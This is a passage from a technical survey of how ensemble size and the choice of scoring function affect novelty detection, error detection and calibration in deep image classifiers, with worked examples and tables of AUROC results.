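### Larger ensembles and vision transformers

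Adding more networks does not make disagreement a good general test of novelty. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) used ensembles of 20 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It compared scores based on the uncertainty of predictions, such as average entropy, with scores based on disagreement, such as mutual information. Each figure below is an average over several formulas. The uncertainty group includes the entropy of the averaged prediction, so this comparison separates the two kinds of score less cleanly than the one on ImageNet-200.

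| Training set | Inputs to detect | AUROC, uncertainty | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.849 | 0.740 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.945 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.714 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

Uncertainty performed best in five of the six tests with unseen classes, and disagreement performed best in both tests with blurred images of known classes. The paper's explanation is that the members' distance from the right probabilities is meaningful for a blurred image of a dog, which still has a correct label, but not for a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, because no probabilities are right for it.

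Mutual information did better on a more recent architecture. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the novel set. Mutual information averaged 0.110 on familiar images and 0.354 on novel ones. Its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.819 for the ensemble's entropy, but its FPR@95 was slightly worse, at 57.0% compared with 56.7%.

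These differences come from a single run and are too small to show which score is better. Still, disagreement did not trail in AUROC here, whereas it had trailed by 0.067 on the same pair of datasets in the 2024 test. The two studies differ in architecture, pretraining, ensemble size and the exact scores, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Mutual information remained worse than maximum probability at detecting errors. The transformer ensemble labelled 85.1% of familiar images correctly. When Turkoglu and colleagues withheld the 20% of predictions with the highest mutual information, accuracy on the rest was 92.4%. It was 94.2% when they instead withheld the 20% with the lowest maximum probability. Many errors occur on ambiguous images, where the ensemble members make similarly uncertain predictions. Mutual information measures only the disagreement between members, so it excludes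 this shared uncertainty.

### Estimating disagreement from a few networks

The members of an ensemble are a small sample of the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. Take the probability of "cat" for one photograph, and let μ and v be its mean and variance over all those possible networks. The obvious estimate of v from M members is their variance around their own average, P:

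(1/M) Σ (pₘ − P)² = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − μ)² − (P − μ)²

The first term on the right averages v. The second is the squared error of a mean of M values, which averages v/M. The estimate therefore averages v(1 − 1/M), which is half the true variance for two networks, 80% for five and 90% for ten. It is too low because P is calculated from the same members. Gillis and colleagues remove this bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M when they estimate the spread.

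Mutual information has roughly the same bias. When the members' predictions are similar, it is approximately the sum over classes of the variance of p(c) divided by 2P(c), so it shrinks by about the same factor. The factor changes a little when the predictions are very different. If half of all possible networks were certain of "cat" and half of "dog", the true mutual information would be 0.693, and the average estimate from a five-member ensemble would be 83% of that.

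The bias scales expected disagreement by the same factor for every photograph, so it doesn't change their order and should not by itself lower AUROC. But going from five members to ten raises the average variance estimate by an eighth, so a threshold set for the smaller ensemble would flag too many inputs when used with the larger one.

Sampling noise changes how inputs rank by disagreement. Suppose the true variance of the members' probabilities is twice as large for a photograph of an airplane as for one of a cat, and the probabilities are normally distributed and independent between the two photographs. The measured variance will still be larger for the cat 26% of the time with five members, 14% with 11, and 6% with 21. A five-member ensemble can therefore rank inputs poorly by disagreement even when the true disagreement would separate the groups well.

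*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) found that uncertainty estimates on a tabular dataset stayed fairly stable as the number of ensemble members varied from 2 to 50. For image classifiers, five members gave similar values to ten, with exceptions such as when training used only 1% of the data. These comparisons concern the level of uncertainty, which can stay steady even when the ranking of individual inputs changes.

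### Comparing members in pairs

Mutual information compares each member with the ensemble's average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes comparing the members with each other instead, on the grounds that any of them might be the true model. The average may not match any possible network, as Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, point out. The resulting score is the *expected pairwise divergence*:

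(1/(M(M − 1))) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because every comparison is between two separately trained networks, the score is free of the 1 − 1/M bias. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) divides by M² and includes each member's comparison with itself, which is always zero. That version is exactly 1 − 1/M times the other for every input, so both rank inputs identically.

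Pairwise divergence is never lower than mutual information and has no upper limit. It is infinite for the predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can also be large when the members agree about the label. Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, and another gives "dog" a probability of one in a million. Mutual information is 0.003, but pairwise divergence is 0.046, mostly because of the ratio between the two small probabilities for "dog". With hundreds of classes, there are many such ratios.

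*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a bounded version of the score that replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two predictions is from their midpoint. When the ensemble has only two members, this midpoint is the ensemble's average, so the score equals mutual information.

Comparing networks in pairs does not solve the problem of shared uncertainty. In the invented example above, pairwise divergence is 0.102 for the airplane and 0.302 for the dog, so it also ranks them in the wrong order.

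The number of comparisons grows with the square of M: 20 for five members and 9,900 for a hundred. Gillis and colleagues timed the scores for 1,000 classes. With five members, pairwise divergence took 0.6 microseconds per input and mutual information 0.8. With a hundred members, they took 176 and 2.9 microseconds. (In their tests, pairwise divergence also detected novel images less well with a hundred members than with five.)

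For a deep ensemble, the extra time for pairwise comparisons hardly matters, because running the networks takes far longer. On the same model of graphics card, Turkoglu and colleagues measured 3.1 milliseconds for one pass through BERT-base, a text network. A hundred passes would take about 310 milliseconds, and the comparisons would add less than 0.1% to that. The extra time matters more for ensembles whose members share most of one network, because they run faster.

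### More training data, less disagreement

Li and colleagues object to any use of disagreement between networks to detect novel inputs. Disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which would disappear with unlimited training photographs of cats, dogs and horses. An airplane would be just as novel as before, so they argue that this uncertainty cannot measure novelty.

They illustrated this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that had a single linear layer on a trained ResNet-18's features. Instead of an ensemble, they used a Gaussian distribution over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed, detection got worse, and performance approached that of a single fixed set of weights.

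Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the rate of this decline. For a given input and n training examples, mutual information under exact Bayesian inference is approximately

(1/(2n)) Σ σ²(c)/p(c), summed over the classes

where p(c) is the true probability of class c and σ²(c) measures how sensitive its estimate is to the training sample. Doubling the training set therefore halves mutual information.

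However, the factor 1/n is the same for every input, so, like 1 − 1/M, it doesn't change the ranking by mutual information. Disagreement's contribution to the total disappears because average entropy doesn't shrink in the same way. The experiment by Li and colleagues used the maximum probability of the averaged prediction, which depends on that total. It shows that averaging over possible weights stops helping as data accumulate, but it doesn't by itself show that mutual information ranks inputs worse.

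The formula may not hold for deep ensembles. It assumes that the model is correctly specified and has one best set of weights, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. They also varied the random seed and the training sample separately on four tasks to measure how much each contributes to disagreement. The sample contributed only 0.21 to 0.55 times as much mutual information as the seed. Even on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, the seed contributed about twice as much as the sample. Disagreement in a deep ensemble therefore comes mostly from randomness in training, and the formula does not guarantee that this part will shrink as 1/n.

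An ensemble's members can still agree about a novel input for various reasons, and adding networks won't reveal the input if they all agree. Li and colleagues found that the uncertainty of networks trained on ImageNet was no higher for striped textures than for familiar images, so the scores they tested detected these textures about as well as chance. Disagreement could flag these textures only if the ensemble's members confidently predicted different labels.

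### When confident networks contradict each other

Disagreement is most useful for inputs on which individual networks are confident but wrong, because a single network's uncertainty is low for those inputs. Xia and Bouganis mention a parallel to ImageNet-O in machine translation, where models sometimes confidently copy a sentence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement detect these failures.

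Disagreement also works well for detecting corrupted photographs. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) used one ResNet-50 to label ImageNet images and an ensemble only to measure disagreement. The ensemble didn't change the labels, so it couldn't improve the results by correcting errors. With thresholds from the 60th percentile of disagreement upwards, the method picked out corrupted images on which the classifier would have been much less accurate than on ordinary ones. As with the blurred CIFAR images, the right label was among the known classes.

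The same idea works across separate language models. People often judge whether a language model's answer is reliable by asking the question several times and checking whether the answers agree. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 conference paper, adds a comparison with a small group of other models of similar size. The method measures how similar in meaning one model's answers are to each other and to the other models' answers. It adds the gap between these two similarities, called the disagreement score, to the variation among the one model's answers. The method needs only a few answers from each model and no extra training.

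On a range of long-form writing tasks, the combined score had a higher AUROC for predicting which answers were correct than variation within one model did. Disagreement between models exposed confident errors that questioning one model repeatedly had missed, especially where a question had nearly one correct answer. These results are evidence about detecting errors rather than novel inputs, because a model can be confidently wrong about a familiar kind of question. Disagreement also misses any mistake that all the models share.

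## How much does each added network improve detection?

Most of the improvement from a deep ensemble comes from its first few networks. In the published measurements, going from 5 networks to 10 usually raises AUROC by 0.01 or less, and going from 10 to 20 usually adds 0.005 or less. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance differences between the trained networks.

The newest measurements use CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) compares ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza et al., 2026) also tests ensembles of 15. Two older studies, *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) and *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov et al., 2022), use CIFAR-100.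 The second also tests ensembles on ImageNet.

### Scoring by the range of the members' predictions

Both 2026 studies use *credal sets*. An ensemble's credal set is the range of probabilities its members span. Suppose a photograph can be labeled only "cat" or "dog", and one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6. The set contains every prediction with a cat probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The detection score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, here 0.673 − 0.325 = 0.348. Adding a third member at 0.7 leaves the score unchanged because 0.7 is already in the range. Adding one at 0.4 instead raises the score to 0.368 because the range now includes 0.5, where entropy is highest.

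Adding a network can widen the range of the ensemble's outputs but never narrow it, so scores rise on familiar images too. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the average score on familiar images was 65% higher with 20 networks than with five. A developer who enlarges such an ensemble has to reset the detection threshold, even though AUROC improves.

The *credal wrapper* applies this score to an ordinary deep ensemble. Wang and colleagues' method, CreDRO, also changes the training. Each member learns only from its highest-loss examples in each batch, and the share differs between members. With five members and batches of 128, the members use 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples.

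### The measured curves

The ± figures show variation over three runs. Rows without them come from results published without error bars. "Entropy" means the entropy of the averaged prediction, and LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Study and score | Training data | Novel images | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 15 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues, credal wrapper | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | – | 0.943 ± 0.006 | 0.953 ± 0.004 | – | 0.957 ± 0.003 |
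| Hofman and colleagues, credal wrapper | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 0.905 ± 0.001 | 0.912 ± 0.000 | – | 0.916 ± 0.000 |
| Wang and colleagues, CreDRO | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | – | 0.966 ± 0.008 | 0.970 ± 0.001 | 0.971 ± 0.003 | 0.974 ± 0.001 |
| Wang and colleagues, CreDRO | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 0.914 ± 0.001 | 0.921 ± 0.000 | 0.924 ± 0.001 | 0.925 ± 0.001 |
| Wang and colleagues, mutual information | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | – | 0.924 ± 0.003 | 0.933 ± 0.005 | 0.953 ± 0.003 | 0.948 ± 0.003 |
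| Wang and colleagues, mutual information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 0.894 ± 0.002 | 0.901 ± 0.001 | 0.904 ± 0.000 | 0.906 ± 0.000 |
| Fathullah and Gales, entropy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | – | 0.872 | 0.870 | – | 0.866 |
| Fathullah and Gales, entropy | CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | – | 0.829 | 0.839 | – | 0.840 |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues, entropy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.823 ± 0.013 | 0.829 ± 0.009 | 0.826 ± 0.005 | – | – |
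| Kotelevskii and colleagues, entropy | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.851 ± 0.006 | 0.865 ± 0.008 | 0.871 ± 0.006 | – | – |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues, entropy | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.498 | 0.519 | 0.526 (M = 9) | – | – |
| Kotelevskii and colleagues, entropy | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.861 (M = 9) | – | – |

The credal wrapper gives the most regular curves. On each of the five novel datasets that Hofman and colleagues tested, going from five to ten networks added between 0.007 and 0.010, and going from ten to twenty added another 0.004 or 0.005. CreDRO's curves have a similar shape but start higher.

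The method that improves most with added networks isn't necessarily the best detector. Of the five methods that Hofman and colleagues tested with more networks, a Bayesian one improved most on house numbers, from 0.843 with five networks to 0.907 with 20. Even with 20, it scored well below the credal wrapper with five.

Changing the score can improve detection more than adding many networks. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary ensemble of five networks detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.894 using mutual information and 0.904 using the credal wrapper. Mutual information required 15 networks to reach 0.904. On scenes and pictures of clothing, the wrapper with five networks scored higher than mutual information with 20. However, mutual information is a weak baseline, and the comparison omits the entropy of the averaged prediction, which often detects novel classes better.

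AUROC can also improve with the false-alarm rate barely changing. Wang and colleagues treat novel images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 appears to be the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. With CreDRO, AUROC on scenes rose from 0.916 to 0.927 between five and 20 networks, but FPR@95 was 30.4% with five, 29.6% with ten and 29.7% with 20. On ImageNet photographs, FPR@95 fell from 42.1% to 37.2%.

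### From one network to five

The 2022 studies also include results for single networks. On LSUN, Kotelevskii and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.830 for the entropy of one network, 0.851 for two, 0.865 for five and 0.871 for ten. Adding a second network gave about half of the gain from one to ten, and increasing to five gave 85%. These shares are close to what the variance formula for averaged scores predicts.

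On a synthetic set called Smooth, adding a second network raised average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.837, and adding more did not improve it further (it was 0.832 with ten). But the variation between runs fell from 0.065 with two networks to 0.032 with three and 0.012 with five, so the three extra networks made a bad result much less likely.

A second network can improve AUROC greatly and still leave detection near chance, as happened on ImageNet-O. AUROC rose from 0.291 with one network to 0.498 with two, the largest jump in these studies, but chance is 0.5 and nine networks reached only 0.526. A single network probably scored far below chance because the images in ImageNet-O are ones that fooled a ResNet, and the networks here were also ResNets.

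How detection changes with M also depends on the novel images. As M grew, the same ensembles trained by Fathullah and Gales got slightly better at detecting LSUN images and slightly worse at detecting house numbers. Testing on one set of novel images is therefore not enough to choose M.

### Are five networks too few?

Five has been the usual ensemble size since Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested it, so many comparisons may test ensembles that are too small. This is most likely for scores based on disagreement, because five members give a noisy estimate of how much networks differ.

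Fathullah and Gales enlarged their ensemble to test whether its small size explained why mutual information had performed worse than they expected from earlier work. On resized LSUN images, going from five networks to 20 raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.792 to 0.809 and that of entropy from 0.829 to 0.840. Mutual information gained more, as the noise argument predicts, but with 20 networks it was still worse than entropy with five. Fathullah and Gales concluded that ensemble size did not explain mutual information's poor performance.

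A study that uses five-member ensembles can therefore underestimate the performance of a large ensemble, especially with a disagreement score. In these data the difference is 0.01 to 0.02 AUROC, which matters when the compared methods differ by no more than that.

### How to measure a curve fairly

With the credal wrapper, going from five networks to ten raised AUROC by 0.010 on house numbers, the largest gain in the table, and by 0.007 on CIFAR-100. Given the variation over three runs, the first gain is a little over twice its standard error and the second more than ten times, so the smaller gain is better established.

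The ordinary ensemble's AUROC on house numbers changed even less smoothly. It rose by 0.009 from five networks to ten and by 0.020 from ten to 15, then fell by 0.005. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the credal wrapper's AUROC also jumped between ten and 15 networks, from 0.946 to 0.961. The wrapper only rescores an ordinary ensemble's predictions, so the most likely explanation is that the 15-member ensembles contained networks that were unusually good at this test.

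In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the scores of four rival credal methods on ImageNet photographs appear to fall by about 0.01 between 15 and 20 networks, while those of the ordinary ensemble and CreDRO rise. The decline is probably an artefact of combining results from separate experiments. For the credal wrapper, Wang and colleagues' figures with five and ten networks are both 0.009 higher than those of Hofman and colleagues, but the two papers' figures with 20 networks are identical on all five novel sets. The 20-network results therefore probably come from different runs than those with fewer networks, perhaps with a different sample of ImageNet.

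Kotelevskii and colleagues report two different AUROCs, 0.858 and 0.844, for five networks on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of known classes. The difference is as large as the whole gain from using nine networks instead of two, and there are no error bars to help explain it.

A fairer method is to train one pool of networks and build every ensemble from it. With a pool of 20, a researcher can draw several hundred random subsets of each size, compute the AUROC of each subset and plot the average for each size. Every network then contributes equally at every size, so one unusually good network can't cause a jump at M = 15. To estimate directly how much the next network helps, the researcher can add one randomly chosen network to each subset and record the change in AUROC. Most of the luck in drawing the original subset cancels because it affects the scores both before and after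 the addition.

Overlapping subsets of one pool of networks, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, vary less than independently trained ensembles. For an average over networks, drawing M from a pool of N without replacement multiplies the variance by 1 − M/N. With a pool of 20, the standard deviation is therefore half that of independently trained ensembles at M = 15 and zero at M = 20, where only one subset exists. The remedy is to train a second pool or to plot the curve only for M well below N.

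The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. With 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images and an AUROC of 0.9, a standard approximation gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.002, which is as large as the ordinary ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100 from 15 networks to 20. Testing every ensemble on the same images removes much of this error from the comparison.

Resampling suits ordinary deep ensembles because their members are interchangeable. In CreDRO, the shares of hard examples used to train the members depend on the ensemble size M, so a researcher has to train each size separately instead of resampling.

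### A power law for log loss

Log loss has a more predictable curve than AUROC. Write μ and v again for the mean and variance of a probability over all possible networks, this time the probability of one photograph's true label. The average P over M members has variance v/M, so expanding −ln P around μ gives an expected log loss of approximately

−ln μ + v/(2μ²M)

The first term is the loss of an ensemble with infinitely many members. The second is the extra loss from having only M members, and it halves each time M doubles.

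Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, studied *calibrated* log loss. This is the loss after rescaling the ensemble's predictions with a single number, the temperature, that makes all of them more or less confident. They found that it closely follows a power law in the number of networks:

calibrated log loss ≈ c + b·Mᵃ, with a negative

Here c is the limit, b is the size of the removable part, and a sets how fast that part shrinks. When a = −1, the curve has the same form as the approximation above. Because the curve is regular, a developer can use a few trained networks to predict the loss of a larger ensemble.

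The results of Fathullah and Gales allow a rough check, although they didn't calibrate the predictions first. Their log loss was 0.76 with five networks and 0.71 with ten. Setting a = −1 and solving for the other two constants gives a loss of 0.66 + 0.5/M for M networks, which predicts 0.685 for 20 networks and 1.16 for one. The measured values were 0.68 and 1.11.

The same extrapolation works for AUROC on some sets of novel inputs but fails on others. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 ensemble tested on CIFAR-100 images, the results with five and ten networks give an AUROC of 0.908 − 0.07/M for M networks. This formula predicts 0.9045 for 20 networks, close to the measured 0.906. On house numbers, the formula is 0.942 − 0.09/M, which stays below 0.942 however many networks are added, but the ensembles of 15 and 20 networks scored 0.953 and 0.948.

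Log loss is an average over individual photographs, and the expected penalty for using a small ensemble is positive on every one of them. Neither this fact nor Jensen's inequality implies much about AUROC, which depends on how the photographs are ranked and includes novel photographs that have no true label. AUROC may approach its limit at a rate of 1/M if the scores behave like the normal model, but it is not guaranteed to do so, or even to rise, as networks are added.

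### Better detection with worse calibration

A network is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. *Calibration error* measures the mismatch. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size.

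Fathullah and Gales found that this error fell sharply at first and then grew.

| Number of networks | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 1.11 | 11.95% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 0.76 | 1.44% |
| 10 | 80.1% | 0.71 | 1.91% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 0.68 | 2.19% |

They attribute the later increase to underconfidence. Single networks are usually overconfident, and averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree. Averaging five networks roughly cancelled the overconfidence, and adding more made the ensemble underconfident. Another of their ensembles supports this explanation. They trained its members with their own method, and these were much better calibrated to begin with, with an average calibration error of 2.54%, but averaging five of them raised the error to 5.48%.

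An ensemble can be underconfident even when its members are calibrated. Suppose, as an idealized case, that five members choose between two equally common classes. Each gives its preferred label a probability of 0.8, is right 80% of the time, and makes errors independently of the others. When several members agree on a label, it is much more likely to be correct than the averaged probability suggests.

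| Vote | Averaged probability | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.80 | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.68 | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.56 | 80.0% |

Every averaged probability in this example is too low, but the probabilities are in the correct order, so a detector that flags the lowest ones first would flag the split votes first. Real networks share many of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it is here and the underconfidence is milder.

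Underconfidence doesn't change AUROC if it preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, but it does affect which answers pass a fixed threshold. A system that withholds every answer with confidence below 0.7 would reject the 4-to-1 votes, although 98.5% of them are right.

Correcting the underconfidence with a temperature can change how the ensemble ranks inputs by their maximum probability when there are more than two classes. Suppose the ensemble gives one photograph probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and another 0.52, 0.48 and 0. The second has the higher maximum. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The maxima become 0.67 and 0.54, so the first photograph now ranks higher. A developer who recalibrates an ensemble should therefore measure detection again.

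### What the extra networks cost

Later networks improve detection less than earlier ones but take about as long to train. Hofman and colleagues measured 2,136 seconds to train one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 21,363 seconds to train ten. On ImageNet, Kotelevskii and colleagues needed 49 hours for one ResNet-50, so nine would take about 441 hours. On ImageNet-R, the third network raised AUROC by 0.006. The fourth and fifth added an average of 0.0025 each, the sixth and seventh 0.001, and the eighth and ninth 0.0005, which is a twelfth of the third network's gain for the same 49 hours of training.

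Each network is trained once but has to process every input the detector receives. Fathullah and Gales measured 2.3 milliseconds per image for one network and 11.5 for five. The number of stored weights also grew fivefold, from 0.8 million to 4 million. Running the networks on separate processors can shorten the processing time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

A better score can take more time per image than the extra networks it replaces. In the timings by Wang and colleagues, running the five networks of a credal wrapper on a batch of test images took 1.9 seconds, and finding the highest and lowest entropy in each credal set took another 124 seconds. The search time doesn't depend directly on M, because the search uses only the lowest and highest probability for each class. A developer who switches from mutual information to the credal score may avoid training ten networks but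 spend more computing time on every image, at least with the general-purpose solver used in those tests.

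## When does adding networks make detection worse?

Adding a network to an ensemble usually helps a little, but in several published curves performance starts to fall as more are added. If the members are interchangeable, a theorem shows that adding one cannot worsen the expected log loss. This guarantee does not extend to AUROC or to decisions made at a threshold.

### A guarantee for convex losses

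Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its average member, so it can't be used to tell whether six networks are better than five. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2025) conclude that adding members never raises the expected loss if and only if the loss is convex.

A loss L is convex if, for any two predictions a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

L(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ tL(a) + (1 − t)L(b)

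A loss is convex if the loss of a weighted average of two predictions is at most the same weighted average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are convex, but the error rate is not, because for a single input it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a wrong label gets the highest probability.

The theorem also requires the members to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Networks that differ only in their random seeds meet this condition, since nothing distinguishes the third from the fifth before training.

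The proof starts from the M smaller ensembles formed by leaving out each member in turn and averaging the rest. Every member appears in M − 1 of them, so the average of their predictions equals the full ensemble's prediction. Because the loss is convex, the full ensemble's loss is at most the average of the smaller ensembles' losses. Because the members are exchangeable, each smaller ensemble has the same expected loss as any ensemble of M − 1 members. The expected loss with M members is therefore no higher than with M − 1.

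Suppose three members assign the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, which gives a log loss of 0.511. The three possible pairs average 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, with losses of 0.288, 0.511 and 0.799, or 0.532 on average. Dropping a member at random therefore raises the loss on average, although dropping the weakest member lowers it. The guarantee holds on average over random training runs, so adding a sixth network to a particular ensemble can still raise its loss.

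The "only if" half means that a nonconvex loss allows at least some ensembles to get worse as members are added. For example, the midpoint of two predictions can have a higher loss than the average of their two losses. If a coin toss decides which prediction comes first, the expected loss with one member is that average, and adding the second member raises it to the loss of the midpoint. Other ensembles may still improve under the same loss.

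Adding a network can make an ensemble worse even when all its members are equally good, if they are not exchangeable. Mattei and Garreau give the example of two independent members and a third that is a copy of the first. All three are equally good individually, but the copy gives the first member's prediction two thirds of the weight. If each prediction has variance s², adding the copy raises the variance of the average from 0.5s² to 0.556s².

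### Skin lesions and dropout masks

Mattei and Garreau illustrated the difference between log loss and accuracy by having a network classify small images of skin lesions as melanoma or benign keratosis, a harmless growth. They trained one small network on 1,548 images and tested it on 443. Each member of their ensembles was that same network with a different dropout mask, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers. The members were not trained separately, but their predictions are exchangeable because the masks are drawn independently.

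Log loss fell steadily as the number of masks grew, while accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend. This was because accuracy rose with ensemble size on the images that an ensemble with unlimited masks would label correctly, but fell on the rest. Log loss fell in both groups.

They prove a version of this split for accuracy, with the added conditions that the members are independent and the ensemble is large enough. With more than two classes, the proof that accuracy falls covers only inputs whose true class has the lowest average score of all. It does not cover an image whose true class has the second-highest average score among 100 classes.

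### How a vote entrenches a mistake

The same split applies to a detector that flags inputs at a threshold, because it makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose each network votes on whether to flag one particular photograph, and the majority decides. Each network is trained separately from a random start, so each has the same chance of flagging this photograph, independently of the others. If that chance is 0.6, a majority of three networks flags it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

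| Chance that one network flags the photograph | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |

If most networks would miss the airplane in a photograph, adding networks makes the vote more likely to miss it too. A single network catches such an airplane 40% of the time by chance, but a larger vote is more likely to follow the majority. For a familiar photograph, the same row shows an improvement, because flagging it would be a false alarm.

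The overall detection rate depends on the mix of easy and hard photographs. Suppose one network has a 0.9 chance of catching each photograph in half of the novel set and a 0.4 chance of catching each one in the other half. One network catches 65.0% of all the novel photographs, three catch 66.2%, five catch 65.4% and eleven catch 62.3%. The rate rises at first because the networks catch more of the easy photographs, then falls because they already catch nearly all of the easy ones and continue to miss more of the hard ones.

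An even number of networks can tie, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 when studying juries. If flagging requires a strict majority, two networks must both flag a photograph. When each network independently has a 0.6 chance of flagging it, two networks flag it with probability 0.36, compared with 0.6 for one and 0.648 for three. A difference between M = 3 and M = 4 may therefore come from the tie rule rather than the extra network.

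Deep ensembles average probabilities instead of counting votes, which makes exact ties rare. Adding members can still entrench a mistake, because the average approaches its expected value and the photograph ends up on whichever side of the threshold that value lies.

Mattei and Garreau found the same pattern among people who had guessed upcoming films' review scores out of 100. For all three films they plotted, squared error fell as the crowd grew. Under two nonconvex losses, which level off for large errors, bigger crowds did better on *Ghost in the Shell*, where the crowd's average was within 10 points of the truth. They did worse on *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where the average was further off.

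### Why AUROC has no guarantee

AUROC needs no threshold, but it too counts yes-or-no outcomes, one for each pair of a novel and a familiar photograph. Mattei and Garreau don't discuss AUROC, but their reasoning also applies to a detector that averages its members' scores. The ensemble ranks a pair correctly if the novel photograph's score minus the familiar one's, averaged over the members, is positive. As members are added, the ensemble becomes more likely to rank a pair correctly if the expected difference is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

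AUROC falls in the following invented example, where the score difference within each pair varies normally from network to network. In half of the pairs, the expected difference is two standard deviations above zero, so one network ranks them correctly 97.7% of the time. In the other half, it is a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, and one network ranks them correctly 40.1% of the time. AUROC is 0.689 with one network, 0.644 with five and 0.566 with 20, and it approaches 0.5 as more are added. No network is worse than any other. One network already ranks the easy pairs almost perfectly, so averaging barely improves those rankings, while it makes errors on the hard pairs more likely.

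The normal model that predicted steady gains excludes this case because it assumes that the expected scores of familiar and novel photographs each form a bell curve, with the novel curve centered at a higher score. Real novel inputs may fall into distinct groups, some of which have lower expected scores than many familiar photographs.

The theorem covers the kind of detector that Xia and Bouganis considered, which averages its members' probabilities that an input is novel. Its expected log loss can't rise as M grows, but its ranking of inputs can get worse.

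### From five output heads to 100

Gillis and colleagues give the clearest recent example of detection getting worse as an ensemble grows. They trained networks to read house numbers and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel inputs. Their ensembles had 5, 10 or 100 *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of one shared network. Because all the heads receive the same features, they are much less independent than the members of a deep ensemble.

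The decline appeared in the pairwise divergence between the heads. Gillis and colleagues defined a range of high disagreement and counted the images in it.

| Number of heads | Familiar images in the band | Novel images in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 52.2% |

They report that the ratio of the novel share to the familiar share fell from 10.9 to 5.8, and link this fall to a flat stretch in the ROC curve with 100 heads. The ROC curve plots hits against false alarms at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Based on the rounded shares in the table, nearly all of the fall came between 10 and 100 heads, and the ratio hardly changed between 5 and 10.

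The ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the band was set using the scores at M = 100 and then applied unchanged to the smaller ensembles. It runs from the 90th to the 99th percentile of familiar scores at M = 100. Disagreement scores rose with the number of heads, so with five heads the same band lay further out in the tail, where novel images would outnumber familiar ones by more anyway.

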